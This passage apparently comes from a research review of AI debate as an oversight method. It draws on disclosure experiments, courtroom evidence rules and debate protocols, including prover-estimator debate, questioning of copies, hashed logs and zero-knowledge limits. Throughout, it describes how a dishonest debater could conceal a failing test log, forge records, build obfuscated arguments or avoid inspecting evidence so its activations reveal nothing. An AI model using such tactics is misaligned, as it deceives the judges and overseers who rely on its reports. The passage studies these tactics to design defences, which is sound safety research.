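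People can also learn from practice alone. Nobody in Sheth's experiment received feedback between rounds, yet guesses about blanks fell by about half a point over the 30 rounds. Sheth also cites an auction experiment by Forsythe and colleagues (1989), in which buyers gradually came to assume the worst about whatever sellers did not disclose.

The order of decisions also affects disclosure. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann compared simultaneous disclosure decisions with essentially sequential ones, and high disclosure costs with low ones. Sequential decisions and low costs each increased disclosure, and together they produced almost full disclosure. Both changes reduce how many steps ahead a player has to think. For example, a player with middling evidence who decides after those with better evidence can see them disclose, instead of having to predict it as in a simultaneous game.

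A juror has few of these advantages. Most jurors decide a single case and never learn what the missing file contained. A human judge of AI debates may judge hundreds of debates, but will learn little about concealment unless the developers reveal afterwards what each debater withheld.

### Competing to be open

In Sheth's competitive version, each of the two senders held a separate number. The receiver guessed both numbers and named a preferred sender. The computer picked that sender with 75% probability and the other with 25%. The picked sender earned points based on the receiver's guess, and the other earned nothing. The receiver's earnings depended on how accurately they had guessed the picked sender's number.

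This gave receivers a reason to prefer a sender whose number they could see. When only one sender disclosed, receivers chose that sender in 482 of 495 cases. Senders responded by disclosing more often, especially when they held a 2 or a 3.

Receivers became no better at reading blanks. The average hidden number fell to 1.62 while the average guess stayed almost unchanged at 2.23, so the error grew. Seeing one sender disclose did not make receivers more suspicious of another sender's blank. They still earned more than receivers with a single sender, because they faced fewer blanks and could favour the more open sender. Most of the benefit seems to have come from greater disclosure, though the gain in earnings was only marginally significant once Sheth removed the advantage of choosing a sender.

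Competition may help less when the evidence is harder to interpret. Sheth contrasts these results with an auction experiment by Penczynski and Zhang (2017), in which competing sellers chose which of several pieces of evidence to show. Competition increased disclosure there too, but buyers did not adjust their bids for this selection and ended up no better off. Sheth suggests that the buyers' task was harder. A receiver who sees a 3 only has to report a 3, while a buyer who sees favourable evidence has to consider what the seller left out. A judge looking at 999 passing logs also has to consider what was left out.

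Sheth's senders both wanted high guesses, and neither could expose the other, so they were also not opponents in the way debaters are. A debate judge could still create similar pressure to disclose by giving credit for opening records, but only if both debaters had records to open. If B holds no logs, A does not need to worry that B will look more open.

### A reader who takes the record at face value

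Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, ask whether an institution can organise the evidence so that a reader who doesn't correct for selective evidence still reaches the right answer.

In their example, two opposing advocates each hold many measurements of the same quantity. A fifth of the measurements are 9 and the rest are 4, so the correct average is 5. One advocate shows only 9s and the other shows only 4s. If the two values get equal space, the reader averages them and gets 6.5.

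The remedy is to assign each measurement its own slot in advance and leave that slot empty if the advocate withholds the measurement. If each advocate has 100 slots, one can fill about 20 with 9s and the other about 80 with 4s, so the average of what the reader sees is 5. The rule works because an advocate cannot use an unfavourable measurement's slot for a favourable one.

The remedy needs two advocates who each hold a lot of evidence, so it does not solve the problem of the test logs. A's one empty slot would show which log was missing, but Cao and Sun's naive reader would ignore it.

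Cao and Sun acknowledge that real readers are less naive than the one in their model. They cite Jin and colleagues and a 2026 experiment by Farina and colleagues as evidence that people correct for selection, but too little. That fits Sheth's receivers, who guessed about 2.3 when they saw a blank, below the average of 3 for all five numbers.

### Which advocates look hardest for facts

The receivers in these games had no advocate searching on their behalf. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested the claim that partisan lawyers uncover more of the relevant facts. In the experiment, 104 first-year law students acted as attorneys in a case about whether the defendant in a tavern stabbing had acted in self-defence.

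The students bought facts from the experimenter, at a price that rose with each purchase, and then chose which to pass to the judge. Half had instructions to advance one party's interests, and part of their pay depended on the verdict. The other half had instructions to help the judge decide fairly. Lind and colleagues also varied whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts favoured the student's side.

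When 25% of the facts favoured their side, partisan students bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for neutral students. When the facts were balanced or favourable, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many they bought. Partisans then passed on almost nothing that hurt their side, while neutral students passed on nearly the same mix as they had found.

Lind and colleagues paired the students' choices to see what a judge would have heard. Two partisans together gave the judge no more distinct facts than two neutral attorneys did, but they shifted the balance towards the weaker side. When 25% of the facts favoured one side, about 36% of the facts presented by two partisans did, because the weaker side had searched longer. Lind and colleagues see this shift as useful protection when the first facts to emerge are misleading by chance, but add that if those facts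 are representative, the judge will underestimate the stronger side's case.

A partisan attorney paired with a neutral one shifted the evidence presented in the partisan's favour, whichever side the facts favoured. Evidence that was 50% favourable to the partisan became 60% favourable when presented, and 75% became 88%. Honest reporting by one side therefore did not fully offset selection by the other, even though both could buy the same facts. In a debate where only A holds the logs, B cannot make even that partial correction. The experimenter also sold facts to anyone willing to pay, so the experiment did not test what happens when a hostile party owns the evidence.

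Partisan procedure may cost more, too. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) simulated decisions about taking care, settling and litigating. Participants spent less on litigation under inquisitorial rules, which give the court a larger role in the investigation, but fewer of them settled. The difference in spending, together with the purchases in the earlier experiment, suggests that some of the extra money spent in an adversarial contest may not produce more facts.

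### When the decisive fact never emerges

Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, examined what people decide when a proceeding fails to reveal the decisive facts. They tested a theory by Shin (1998), which predicts that deciders in adversarial and inquisitorial procedures will differ systematically in how they treat this failure. The participants did not reason as the theory describes. Those in the adversarial procedure were more inclined to split the amount at stake equally than those in the inquisitorial one.

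An equal split rewards concealment, even though it looks fair, because a party that would lose everything if the truth came out can get half by hiding it. A debate judge who gives a probability instead of naming a winner can do much the same thing by answering 50%. If the developers reward debaters in proportion to that probability, A gets half the reward for a win by hiding log 612 and nothing by revealing it.

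### Telling a judge how to treat silence

These experiments give developers a reason to tell a human judge how to treat missing evidence. Unaided readers tend to be too generous when evidence is missing, and debaters trained to win would probably learn to exploit this, as the senders did. But Sheth gave receivers no instruction about blanks, so the results don't show whether guidance would work. An instruction could also make a judge too suspicious of missing evidence.

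Sheth's counts of hidden numbers let us calculate how many points a receiver would have earned on average by making the same guess about every blank.

| Guess about every blank | One sender | Competing senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 96 |
| 1.5 | 94 | 98 |
| 2 | 96 | 96 |
| 2.5 | 89 | 87 |

With one sender, always guessing 1, as theory recommends, earns no more than always guessing 2.5. Telling people to assume the worst would have made them too suspicious instead of too generous, and they would have earned no more. With competing senders, who hid fewer middling numbers, always guessing 1 comes close to the best guess.

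The calculation assumes that senders would not react to the rule. If they knew that every blank would produce a guess of 1, anyone with a higher number would do better to show it, and the rule would become accurate. So debaters should know about the instruction before they decide what to disclose, and judges should apply it consistently. AI debaters could adapt to such a rule over thousands of training rounds, whereas Sheth's senders had only 30.

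Accidental losses change this, because no rule can make A produce a log that no longer exists. As with the penalties modelled earlier, as the rule deters more concealment, accidents account for a larger share of the missing logs. If A stopped hiding failures, the chance that a missing log recorded a failure would fall from the earlier 47% to about 0.1%, but the judge would have to keep ruling against A to maintain the deterrent. The rule would then penalise A for losing records, and developers should justify it on that basis instead of telling the judge that a missing log probably recorded a failure.

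B could also exploit a judge who has learned to distrust silence. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model a court in which one party questions the other to suggest that it withheld relevant evidence. Without appropriate safeguards, this questioning makes verdicts worse. A debater rewarded for winning has a reason to allege concealment in every debate, even when nothing is missing. One safeguard would be requiring B to identify the missing item and explain what it would show, as Leggatt did in *Efobi*.

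Developers could also give judges the feedback that most jurors never get. They can run practice debates in which they decide what evidence A holds, let the judge rule, and then reveal what A withheld. They could also show the judge a running count of how often missing logs turned out to record failures. If A behaves the same way in real debates as in practice, a judge who knows that, say, 70% of missing logs recorded failures can interpret A's silence better than one who has only heard that silence is suspicious.

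## Theory of debate protocols: silence as concession and the questioning of copies

In AI debate, the judge usually holds silence against the debater that fails to object, whereas a court holds it against the party that has the evidence. The debate rule favours a lying debater when only that debater has the evidence.

### Silence as an admission

In the one-pixel game, Irving and colleagues treat Bob's decision not to reveal a pixel as an admission that Alice is telling the truth. Suppose Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is a cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, where there is none. If she were wrong, Bob could reveal a green pixel there and win. He doesn't, so the judge can believe her without seeing any pixels. Irving and colleagues played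 the game informally and found it extremely hard to lie once the debaters knew how to play.

US civil procedure saves effort in a similar way by treating a fact as admitted if a party doesn't respond within 30 days to a request to admit it. Both rules make sense when the silent side is in a position to know the answer.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse a game that shows how much accuracy a judge loses by ignoring silence. The world consists of many separate facts, which the debaters take turns revealing. They leave out lies about single facts, because the opponent could point one out and the judge could test it. The judge updates correctly on the facts revealed but infers nothing from the debaters' choice of facts. Kovařík and Carey prove that this debate leads to the true answer if that answer depends on no more facts than each debater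 can reveal; with fewer turns, the error can be large.

Suppose both debaters can read all 1,000 test logs and each may reveal ten. Every test passed, but the judge initially thinks there is a 50% chance that exactly one failed. After seeing 20 passing logs, a judge who ignores silence still puts the chance of a failure at 49.5%. A judge who takes silence into account would notice that B wanted a failing log, could search for one and showed none, and would conclude that every test passed.

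### Objections that nobody raises

*Writeup* describes debate rules that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed at OpenAI in 2019, using human debaters and tricky physics questions. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often ignored questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case, so the researchers added more structure.

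Under the 2019 rules, each debater supports its position with a few short claims and may object to the other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and this repeats until the debaters reach a limit on rounds or have nothing left to challenge. The judge then decides the last, narrow dispute, and its winner wins the debate.

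If the debate ends early because the debaters conceded every objection, Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to conclude that a conceded objection would more likely than not have proved valid, and that no other claim has an obvious flaw the judge would have accepted.

They are "pretty sure" that the judge should not update this way, because a debater may concede for tactical reasons. Suppose an honest debater has a 90% chance of winning, and its opponent raises an objection that the honest debater could defeat 80% of the time. Challenging the objection would make the whole debate depend on it and cut the honest debater's chance of winning to 80%. If conceding would reduce that chance by less, the honest debater should concede. The judge then assumes that the objection was probably valid, although it would have failed 80% of the time. The right inference depends on when debaters concede, which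 depends on what they expect the judge to infer.

A debater may also stay silent about one claim because another is a better target. Irving and colleagues want exposing one flaw to be enough, even if the opponent made several arguments. They contrast this with competitive debating, which penalises a debater for leaving any argument unanswered. The 2019 rules also limit each debater's objections to 250 characters a round, so a debater may not have room for all of its objections.

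### When the honest side cannot find the error

How much the judge should learn from a missing objection depends on how likely the opponent was to find an error. Let $p$ be the judge's starting probability that Alice's claim is true, and let $c$ be the chance that Bob would expose the error if the claim were false. If Bob can never refute a true claim, then

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{no refutation}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

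Starting from even odds, the judge should be 95% confident in the claim if Bob would have caught 95% of errors, but only 53% confident if he would have caught 10%. If he had no chance of catching one, the judge should stay at 50%.

Private evidence reduces $c$ to about zero because Bob has nothing to search. An obfuscated argument can do the same even when Bob has everything Alice has. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about prime numbers. Alice says that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that she is wrong. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. To refute her, Bob must pick a range that does, but finding it means factoring the number, a problem so hard that RSA encryption relies on it.

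Alice can build such arguments on almost any topic. To defend a false claim, she picks a statement S that both debaters consider 50% likely. She then says that S is true and that if S is true, so is her claim. Exactly one of these two statements is false, because in formal logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. Neither debater knows which one is false. Alice can defend each statement in the same way, and after ten rounds of splitting she has 1,024 statements, only one of them false. If Bob picks a branch at random each time, he has a one in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

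Barnes and colleagues ran into the problem in practice when one of them played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. The researcher believed that it must, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could argue the opposite from Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, and the researcher could not find the flaw in that argument.

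Under the 2019 rules, the judge would treat this honest failure to object as a sign that the argument was sound. A court makes a similar mistake if it presumes the worst about a file that a party lost by accident, which is why US courts must find intent before they presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable. But a debate judge can't excuse every debater who says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long argument that was entirely correct, and the judge could hardly tell the two cases apart.

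### Protocols that don't need Bob to find the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with prover-estimator debate, in which Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that smaller claim until they reach one that a human can judge directly. Alice earns a starting reward that depends on how well Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. Her only other reward comes from correctly identifying his errors, and it is proportional to their size.

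This shifts the burden of proof to Alice, because Bob wins if neither debater can locate the flaw. Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the error among ten more claims in the next round, he is off by about one point, so she gains very little from obfuscation.

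An honest Alice can win if she meets two conditions. She must know the correct answer to every smaller claim, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims can't easily overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number $\rho$. If each smaller answer has at most a chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

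Suppose Alice says that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. The majority would be overturned if a quarter of the supportive studies (a sixth of all studies) were flawed, which gives a $\rho$ of 4. An argument that needs all of its 1,000 claims to be true has a $\rho$ of 1,000. If one claim chosen at random is wrong, each claim has only a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one, but the conclusion is always overturned.

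If Alice can't find a stable argument, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones. They also think people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgements being precisely right.

Their guarantee against a dishonest Alice is that, for any strategy she adopts, some Bob can keep her reward low. This holds only on average across many questions, and Bob's strategy may depend on hers. The computing power he needs grows exponentially with the number of claims she makes at each step. One factor in the formula is $2^{3q}$ for $q$ claims, or about a billion for ten. Three of the authors found and fixed an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

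*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. Alice again breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob calculates $\rho$, and Alice loses immediately if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion, so he doesn't need to know which one is false.

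Suppose Alice argues that most papers in a field support her, and claims that two-thirds do. If at most half actually do, then at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supportive are not. Checking one of those papers at random therefore has at least a 25% chance of exposing her, and checking ten has at least a 94% chance. If she instead claims that only 50 of 99 papers support her, one bad paper would overturn her majority, and with a limit of 4 she loses without further debate.

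For an argument with $d$ levels, each run catches a false answer with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With a $\rho$ of 4 and three levels, that minimum is one in 64, so 191 runs would give at least a 95% chance of catching it. If each claim split into 99 smaller ones, checking the whole argument would mean judging 970,299 claims.

Honesty is each debater's best strategy in this protocol whatever the other does, and on every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that can be queried but not analysed. The number of human judgements needed to find a flaw reliably still grows in proportion to $\rho^d$.

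Both protocols give the debaters the same input, so neither guarantee covers private evidence. Random picking could still help with private evidence, because B only has to understand how the argument fits together. If A had to open whichever log B drew at random, B could check the claim that most tests passed, even without having seen any logs in advance. In prover-estimator debate, A would choose where the debate goes next and could avoid log 612.

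Picking logs at random does little to check the claim that no test failed, because it would usually miss a single failing log, as would spot checks by the judge. Limiting $\rho$ to 4 would make matters worse, because A would lose even if every test had passed.

### Which claims have a short proof

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 results mainly concern questions where the correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that can be checked efficiently. Many claims about private evidence have a short proof for only one answer, or for neither. None of these papers uses that distinction to decide whose silence should count as a concession, but the distinction extends naturally to the test logs.

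| What A says | Short proof if true | Short refutation if false |
|---|---|---|
| "One of my tests passed" | Any passing log | None |
| "None of my tests failed" | None | Any failing log |
| "Log 612 records a pass" | Log 612 | Log 612 |
| "About 3% of deployments will fail" | None | None |

If A says that one of its tests passed, A can prove this by opening a passing log. If A doesn't, the judge should count that against it, unless it has a good explanation, such as trade secrets in every log. The judge should infer nothing from B's silence here, because B would need all 1,000 logs to show that none recorded a pass.

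If A claims that no test failed, A cannot prove it by opening a few logs, but B could refute it with a single log that shows a failure. B's failure to produce one supports A's claim only if B could search all the logs. If A refuses to give B access, the judge can hold that refusal against A.

A claim about a particular log is the easiest to settle, because opening that log shows whether the claim is true. The judge can ask A to open log 612 and treat a refusal as evidence that the log records a failure. B therefore benefits whenever it gets A to replace a general claim with a specific one.

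No disclosure rule can directly settle the claim that about 3% of deployments will fail, because any single deployment is consistent with it, whether that deployment fails or succeeds. Irving and colleagues note that even a simple statistic about existing data, such as an average, needs many rounds of splitting the data, as in the prime-counting example. That method can't be applied to future deployments because there is no data on them to split.

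A could disclose the records of 1,000 earlier deployments, of which 30 failed. These records would support a true failure rate of roughly 2% to 4% if future deployments resemble the earlier ones. The debaters could argue about that resemblance, but no document in A's files would prove it. Disclosure can still help test the claims behind the forecast. For example, if A claimed that the records included every failed deployment, B could refute this by finding one that was left out, provided B had access to A's files.

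### Questioning separate copies

Barnes and colleagues introduced the questioning of copies because dishonest debaters kept exploiting vague language. In one of their examples, a dishonest debater says that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It argues that two primes lie "between 5 and 10". If the range includes 5, there are two, but the debater has counted 5 twice in its total. If the range excludes 5, there is only one. The debater wants to choose the meaning after seeing which part of its argument the opponent attacks.

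The rule prevents this by letting the opponent question copies of the debater as it was when it made the claim. The copies don't know what happened later in the debate and can't communicate with each other. If they all give the claim the same meaning, the opponent attacks whichever part of the argument that meaning makes false. If they contradict each other, the opponent shows the contradiction to the judge.

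A deposition also commits a witness to an account before trial. But the carmaker's engineer remembers the earlier questions, can guess what the lawyer is trying to establish and may have rehearsed. The lawyer could question two engineers separately, but they might have talked beforehand, or might disagree only because they remember different things. No court can erase an engineer's memory of the first session and then question the engineer again.

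Barnes and colleagues could only approximate the rule with human debaters. In one untested version, each debater has a partner who leaves the room. When someone questions an earlier statement, the partner answers after seeing only the debate up to that point. The other team wins if it can tell the partner's answer from the debater's. A commenter pointed out that with yes-or-no questions, the debater and partner could always match by both answering "yes".

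Barnes and colleagues report that for debaters with unlimited computing power, the questioning of copies extends debate from PSPACE to a class called NEXP. This class includes questions whose "yes" answers may have exponentially long proofs. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove what it adds when the honest debater has limited computing power. Suppose answering a question takes $T$ steps of computation and an amount of memory $S$, and that each request for human judgement has length $l$. The theorems put these upper limits on the work involved, leaving out constant factors:

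| | Without questioning of copies | With questioning of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Each honest debater's work | $T \log T$ | $T \log T$ |
| Judge's work | $S \log T$ | $l \log T$ |
| Requests for human judgement | A fixed number | A fixed number |

The judge's work no longer depends on how much memory the computation uses. If the memory holds a million bits and a request takes a thousand, the judge's limit falls by a factor of 1,000.

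If copies cannot be questioned, Alice has to state everything in memory halfway through the computation. Bob says which half contains the error, they repeat the process on that half, and the judge has to check each of her descriptions. If copies can be questioned, Alice commits to a record of every step. Bob names the step that is wrong, and the judge reads only the few entries needed to check it.

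This protocol also avoids obfuscated arguments, because an honest Bob can rerun the computation and find the faulty step. But it requires Alice to spell out her whole argument, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare to documenting how and why every part of a large piece of software works. Bob also needs access to everything the computation uses, which he doesn't have when Alice holds private evidence.

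Copies can also stop a debater from choosing convenient random noise in a simulation, a problem that Irving and colleagues left open. In the 2023 protocol, Alice states the probability of each random event, and each debater gets a number between 0 and 1 from a copy of the other. They add the two numbers, keep only the fractional part and use it to decide whether the event happens. The result is truly random if either number is, so neither debater can steer it.

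Bob can still object to one of Alice's probabilities. In an example about reviewing research on caffeine, Alice might say there is a 75% probability that a human would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of people, and Alice wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to 75%. The protocol saves the judge work only if small errors in such probabilities have a limited effect on the final answer.

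Questioning copies of A is less powerful when B can't see A's logs. Barnes and colleagues' argument relies on each debater knowing everything the other knows, so that the honest one can recognise a consistent but false answer. If B asks ten copies of A whether log 612 records a pass, all ten may say "yes" because A learned to in training, and B can't tell that the answer is false.

B would do better to ask for a detail, such as the car's stopping distance. If two copies independently made up a figure from 50 equally plausible values, they would agree only 2% of the time. Copies of the same model might not choose independently, however, so they could agree more often. Even so, B would have a specific claim about log 612, which the judge could test by asking A to open the log.

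The rule can also hurt honest debaters. Barnes and colleagues let the questioner ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If each copy of an honest debater has an independent 5% chance of misunderstanding the question, the chance that at least one of ten answers is wrong is about 40%. Showing the judge all the answers would reduce this problem, much as the completeness rule limits selective quotation in court.

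Training may be unstable too. A dishonest debater benefits from giving answers that its own copies can predict but its opponent can't, even though the opponent is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which a team loses unless both its members make the same move. They think this game has no equilibrium, or stable combination of strategies, so training might never stabilize.

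### Reading the opponent's activations

A debater could read its opponent's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it works, instead of asking a copy of the opponent what it meant. Irving and colleagues, who suggested this, would treat the activations as fixed during training so that the opponent does not learn to adjust them to influence the debater reading them. A later proposal adds transparency tools, which help interpret a network's internal workings, and lets a debater win by showing the judge evidence that its opponent is being deceptive.

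Spotting a lie in the activations does not prove it to the judge. The judge can't read millions of numbers, so B has to persuade the judge of what they mean. A can deny it, and a dishonest B could make the same accusation against an honest A, so the accusation itself needs evidence.

The judge might instead rely on a lie detector with a known error rate. Suppose it flags 90% of lies and 5% of honest statements, and A lies in one debate out of ten. Two-thirds of flagged statements would then be lies, so a flag would be useful evidence, but a judge who ruled against A after every flag would be wrong a third of the time.

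Even a perfect lie detector would show only what A believes. If A never opened log 612, its activations would contain nothing about the failure. A debater that expects inspection therefore has a reason not to look, just as a company does when it must disclose only the harmful documents it knows about.

Inspection may be most useful for helping B decide what to ask for. If A's activations suggest that it is avoiding log 612, B can ask the judge to order A to open that log. The judge then needs to read only one page, provided it is genuine, instead of evaluating a disputed interpretation of a neural network.

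## Theory of authenticated and confidential evidence in AI debate

When debater A opens log 612, it settles the dispute only if A could not have written it for the debate. Irving and colleagues' example of a coin that is never shown relies on the same condition, that what the debaters reveal cannot be a lie.

Every disclosure rule depends on evidence being authentic. If debater A can forge a passing log, it can use the forgery to answer a discovery request or satisfy a disclosure duty. The judge then has no reason to draw an adverse inference, because nothing appears to be missing. Suppose the judge thinks log 612 is equally likely to record a pass or a failure, and A forges a pass whenever the real log records a failure. If nobody can detect forgeries, a passing log leaves the judge's probability of a real pass at 50%. If checks catch 90% of forgeries, a passing log that survives them still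 has about a 9% chance of being fake.

### How courts establish that evidence is genuine

US courts set a low bar for authentication. *Authenticating Digital Evidence* (Grimm, Capra and Joseph, 2017) explains that a party only has to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that an item is what the party claims. The engineer who ran the tests could identify log 612 under oath and would risk prosecution for lying. Metadata, such as the time a computer saved the file, might confirm or contradict that testimony. Federal rules also generally require the original document to prove its contents, though courts usually accept a copy if nobody raises a genuine doubt about the original.

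Since December 2017, parties have been able to authenticate electronic evidence with a written certification instead of testimony, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Fed. R. Evid. 902*. The person certifying a copied file usually compares its hash with the original's. A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash.

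AI-generated fakes make a low standard for authentication riskier. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal evidence rules, has prepared but not approved a rule on deepfakes. Under the draft, a party objecting to an item would first have to offer enough evidence to support a finding that the item is fake. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the judiciary's wider AI project.

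The draft rule would work badly for debater B because B has never seen the real log 612 and so has little chance of producing evidence that A's version is fake. Software can check a page with little computation, so a debate protocol should make A prove that every page is genuine, whether or not B objects.

A genuine log can still be wrong, for instance if an automated grader recorded a failed test as a pass. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) considers a similar problem with machine-learning output. A party that can't explain how a system reached its result could instead show how the system was trained and use validation studies to show that its error rate is low. Developers would need similar studies for any grader whose logs they let debaters cite.

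### How a protocol can do the same

If the system holds a copy of a document, a program can check that a debater's quotation matches it word for word, as some AI debate experiments have done. This check catches invented words, but not a quotation that stops just before an important exception. It also doesn't work when the debater holds the only copy.

If the test equipment publishes a hash of each log as soon as the test ends, A can keep the logs private, and anyone can check a log that A later discloses against its published hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a similar system for AI agents' messages, approvals and tool results, with the hashes anchored on a blockchain. It aims only to let investigators tell an unchanged record from one that no longer matches its hash. In a debate, the hashes would also fix the number of logs, so A could not renumber them and claim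 to have run 999 tests.

If debater A flips a coin alone, writes down "heads" and publishes a hash of the note, the hash proves only that A wrote "heads". To prove how the coin landed, someone other than A has to record it.

Commercial tools for monitoring AI agents generally collect records from the agent itself or its operator's systems, so a compromised agent can falsify its own history. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a protocol in which each service the agent uses signs a receipt for the request it received, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and adds it to a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

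A receipt is about half a kilobyte, and creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds in Figuera's tests. But services have no particular reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts current adoption at zero. The lack of adoption matters less for AI debate, since developers who run the debaters' tools can build receipts into them. They would still have to trust the tools, because a service that colludes with the agent's operator can sign a false receipt.

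Outsiders would find such records harder to trust. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that AI providers can authenticate signed tool calls, but third parties cannot yet verify them. Of the 20 methods it reviews for governing deployed AI, 15 already have commercial technology behind them, but treating them as ready assumes that the operator cooperates. So a developer could use signed tool results in its own debates well before a regulator could rely on them.

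### Recording what each debater received

Authentication shows that the pages A opens are real, but not which pages A withheld. To show this, the system could keep a possession log, a record of every file and tool result that a debater received. The judge would then know what A held and could draw a stronger inference if A withheld any of it.

In the economic models, a party with bad evidence can pass for one that has no evidence. A possession log makes this much harder. When A produced 999 of 1,000 logs and each log had a one-in-1,000 chance of being lost in storage, the judge could be only 47% confident that the missing log recorded a failure. If the possession log shows that all 1,000 logs reached A intact, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of being lost afterwards, the judge can be 99.9% confident.

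If the possession log includes the contents of each file, the judge can open the system's copy of log 612, or give B the whole set to search, without having to infer anything. When the files are secret or too large to store twice, a list of hashes is enough to support an inference. The receipts in Figuera's protocol contain hashes of what the agent sent and received, not the material itself. A list like this would work much like a privilege log in court. B could see that A received a file from the test server at a certain time and demand the file that matches the hash, and A would have to produce it or accept the consequences of refusing.

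The list also has to be complete. Figuera points out that a log operator could return only 10 of 20 receipts, and each of the 10 would pass every check. The operator could sign a statement that its answer is exhaustive, the owner could download the entire log and search it, or services could send each receipt to several independent logs. In a debate, the system could number its deliveries to A, which would make any gap visible.

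Even a complete possession log would not cover knowledge stored in a model's weights, such as A having learned in training that this type of braking software fails in heavy rain. This is less of a problem when both debaters are copies of the same model, because B can then raise the point itself, and the log covers what each copy received later. If the debaters are different models, or one has had extra training, the log omits what only one of them learned in training, and the other can't raise it. A list of the training documents would not help much, since it can't show what the model retained.

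Irving and colleagues also note that debaters could use information from past debates, so the system would have to log a debater's stored memories like any other file. The log would miss anything that reached A through an unrecorded channel and anything A worked out for itself, such as a pattern across 40 files that shows the tests avoided wet roads.

A can also exploit a possession log by never opening log 612, so that the possession log correctly shows A never received it. Developers could respond by recording every file A could have opened and treating A as holding all of them, much as courts hold a party responsible for documents it could have obtained by asking.

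### Proving a claim about hidden data

A may have a good reason to keep its evidence hidden, such as a trade secret or a patient's privacy. It could then use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the test equipment has published hashes of all 1,000 logs. A could prove that the logs matching those hashes all record a pass, without disclosing any of them.

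This works because the check is an ordinary computation on files A already has. Many checks also need answers from outside, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory result. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, ask whether someone can always verify such a claim while the data stays hidden. In one of their examples, an AI system designs a drug molecule. A possible business partner wants to know that the molecule passes certain tests, but needs a sample to run them, and a sample would reveal the secret structure.

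Chiesa and colleagues prove that no general method can do this. The result holds even if the judge may spend as long on the check as the original computation took, or considerably longer. It also holds under a much weaker form of privacy, in which the judge may learn part of the secret but must not be able to recover all of it.

The proof uses a table of random zeros and ones. With 100 columns, it has $2^{100}$ rows, about $10^{30}$, each with its own label. A claims that at least one row contains only zeros, and A's secret is the label of such a row. In the drug example, each label is a molecule, each column is a test, and a zero is a pass. Looking up an entry requires the row's label, just as testing a molecule requires having it. Anyone who knows A's secret label can check the row by reading 100 entries. Without the label, even a judge that read a trillion rows would have less than a one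 in a quintillion chance of finding that row.

About 37% of such tables have no row of zeros, which makes A's claim false. Suppose a protocol lets an honest A convince the judge without revealing the label. A cheating A can pick any row, pretend that it contains only zeros, and send the same messages that an honest A would send if that were true. The judge has to accept the honest A and reject the cheating one. The two situations differ only in that row, so the judge must read it to tell them apart, and to read it the judge must know the label. Any protocol that reliably catches a cheating A therefore reveals the label.

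Adding an opponent doesn't help keep a secret from the judge. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only A knows it, A has to hide it from B and the judge together, because they might cooperate. Chiesa and colleagues therefore treat B and the judge as a single checker. If a debate could keep the secret, this combined checker could verify A's claim without learning the secret, which their first result rules out. The proof assumes that an honest B needs only a manageable amount of computing time, so it doesn't cover debates in which B needs far more. The 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids the problem by having A announce its data at the start.

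The result concerns the worst case, in which every table entry is random and independent. Real molecules with similar structures often behave alike, so a partner might learn something useful by testing a molecule similar to the secret one. Private checks may still be possible for some questions, but developers can't count on finding one for every question.

### Signed answers from an outside source

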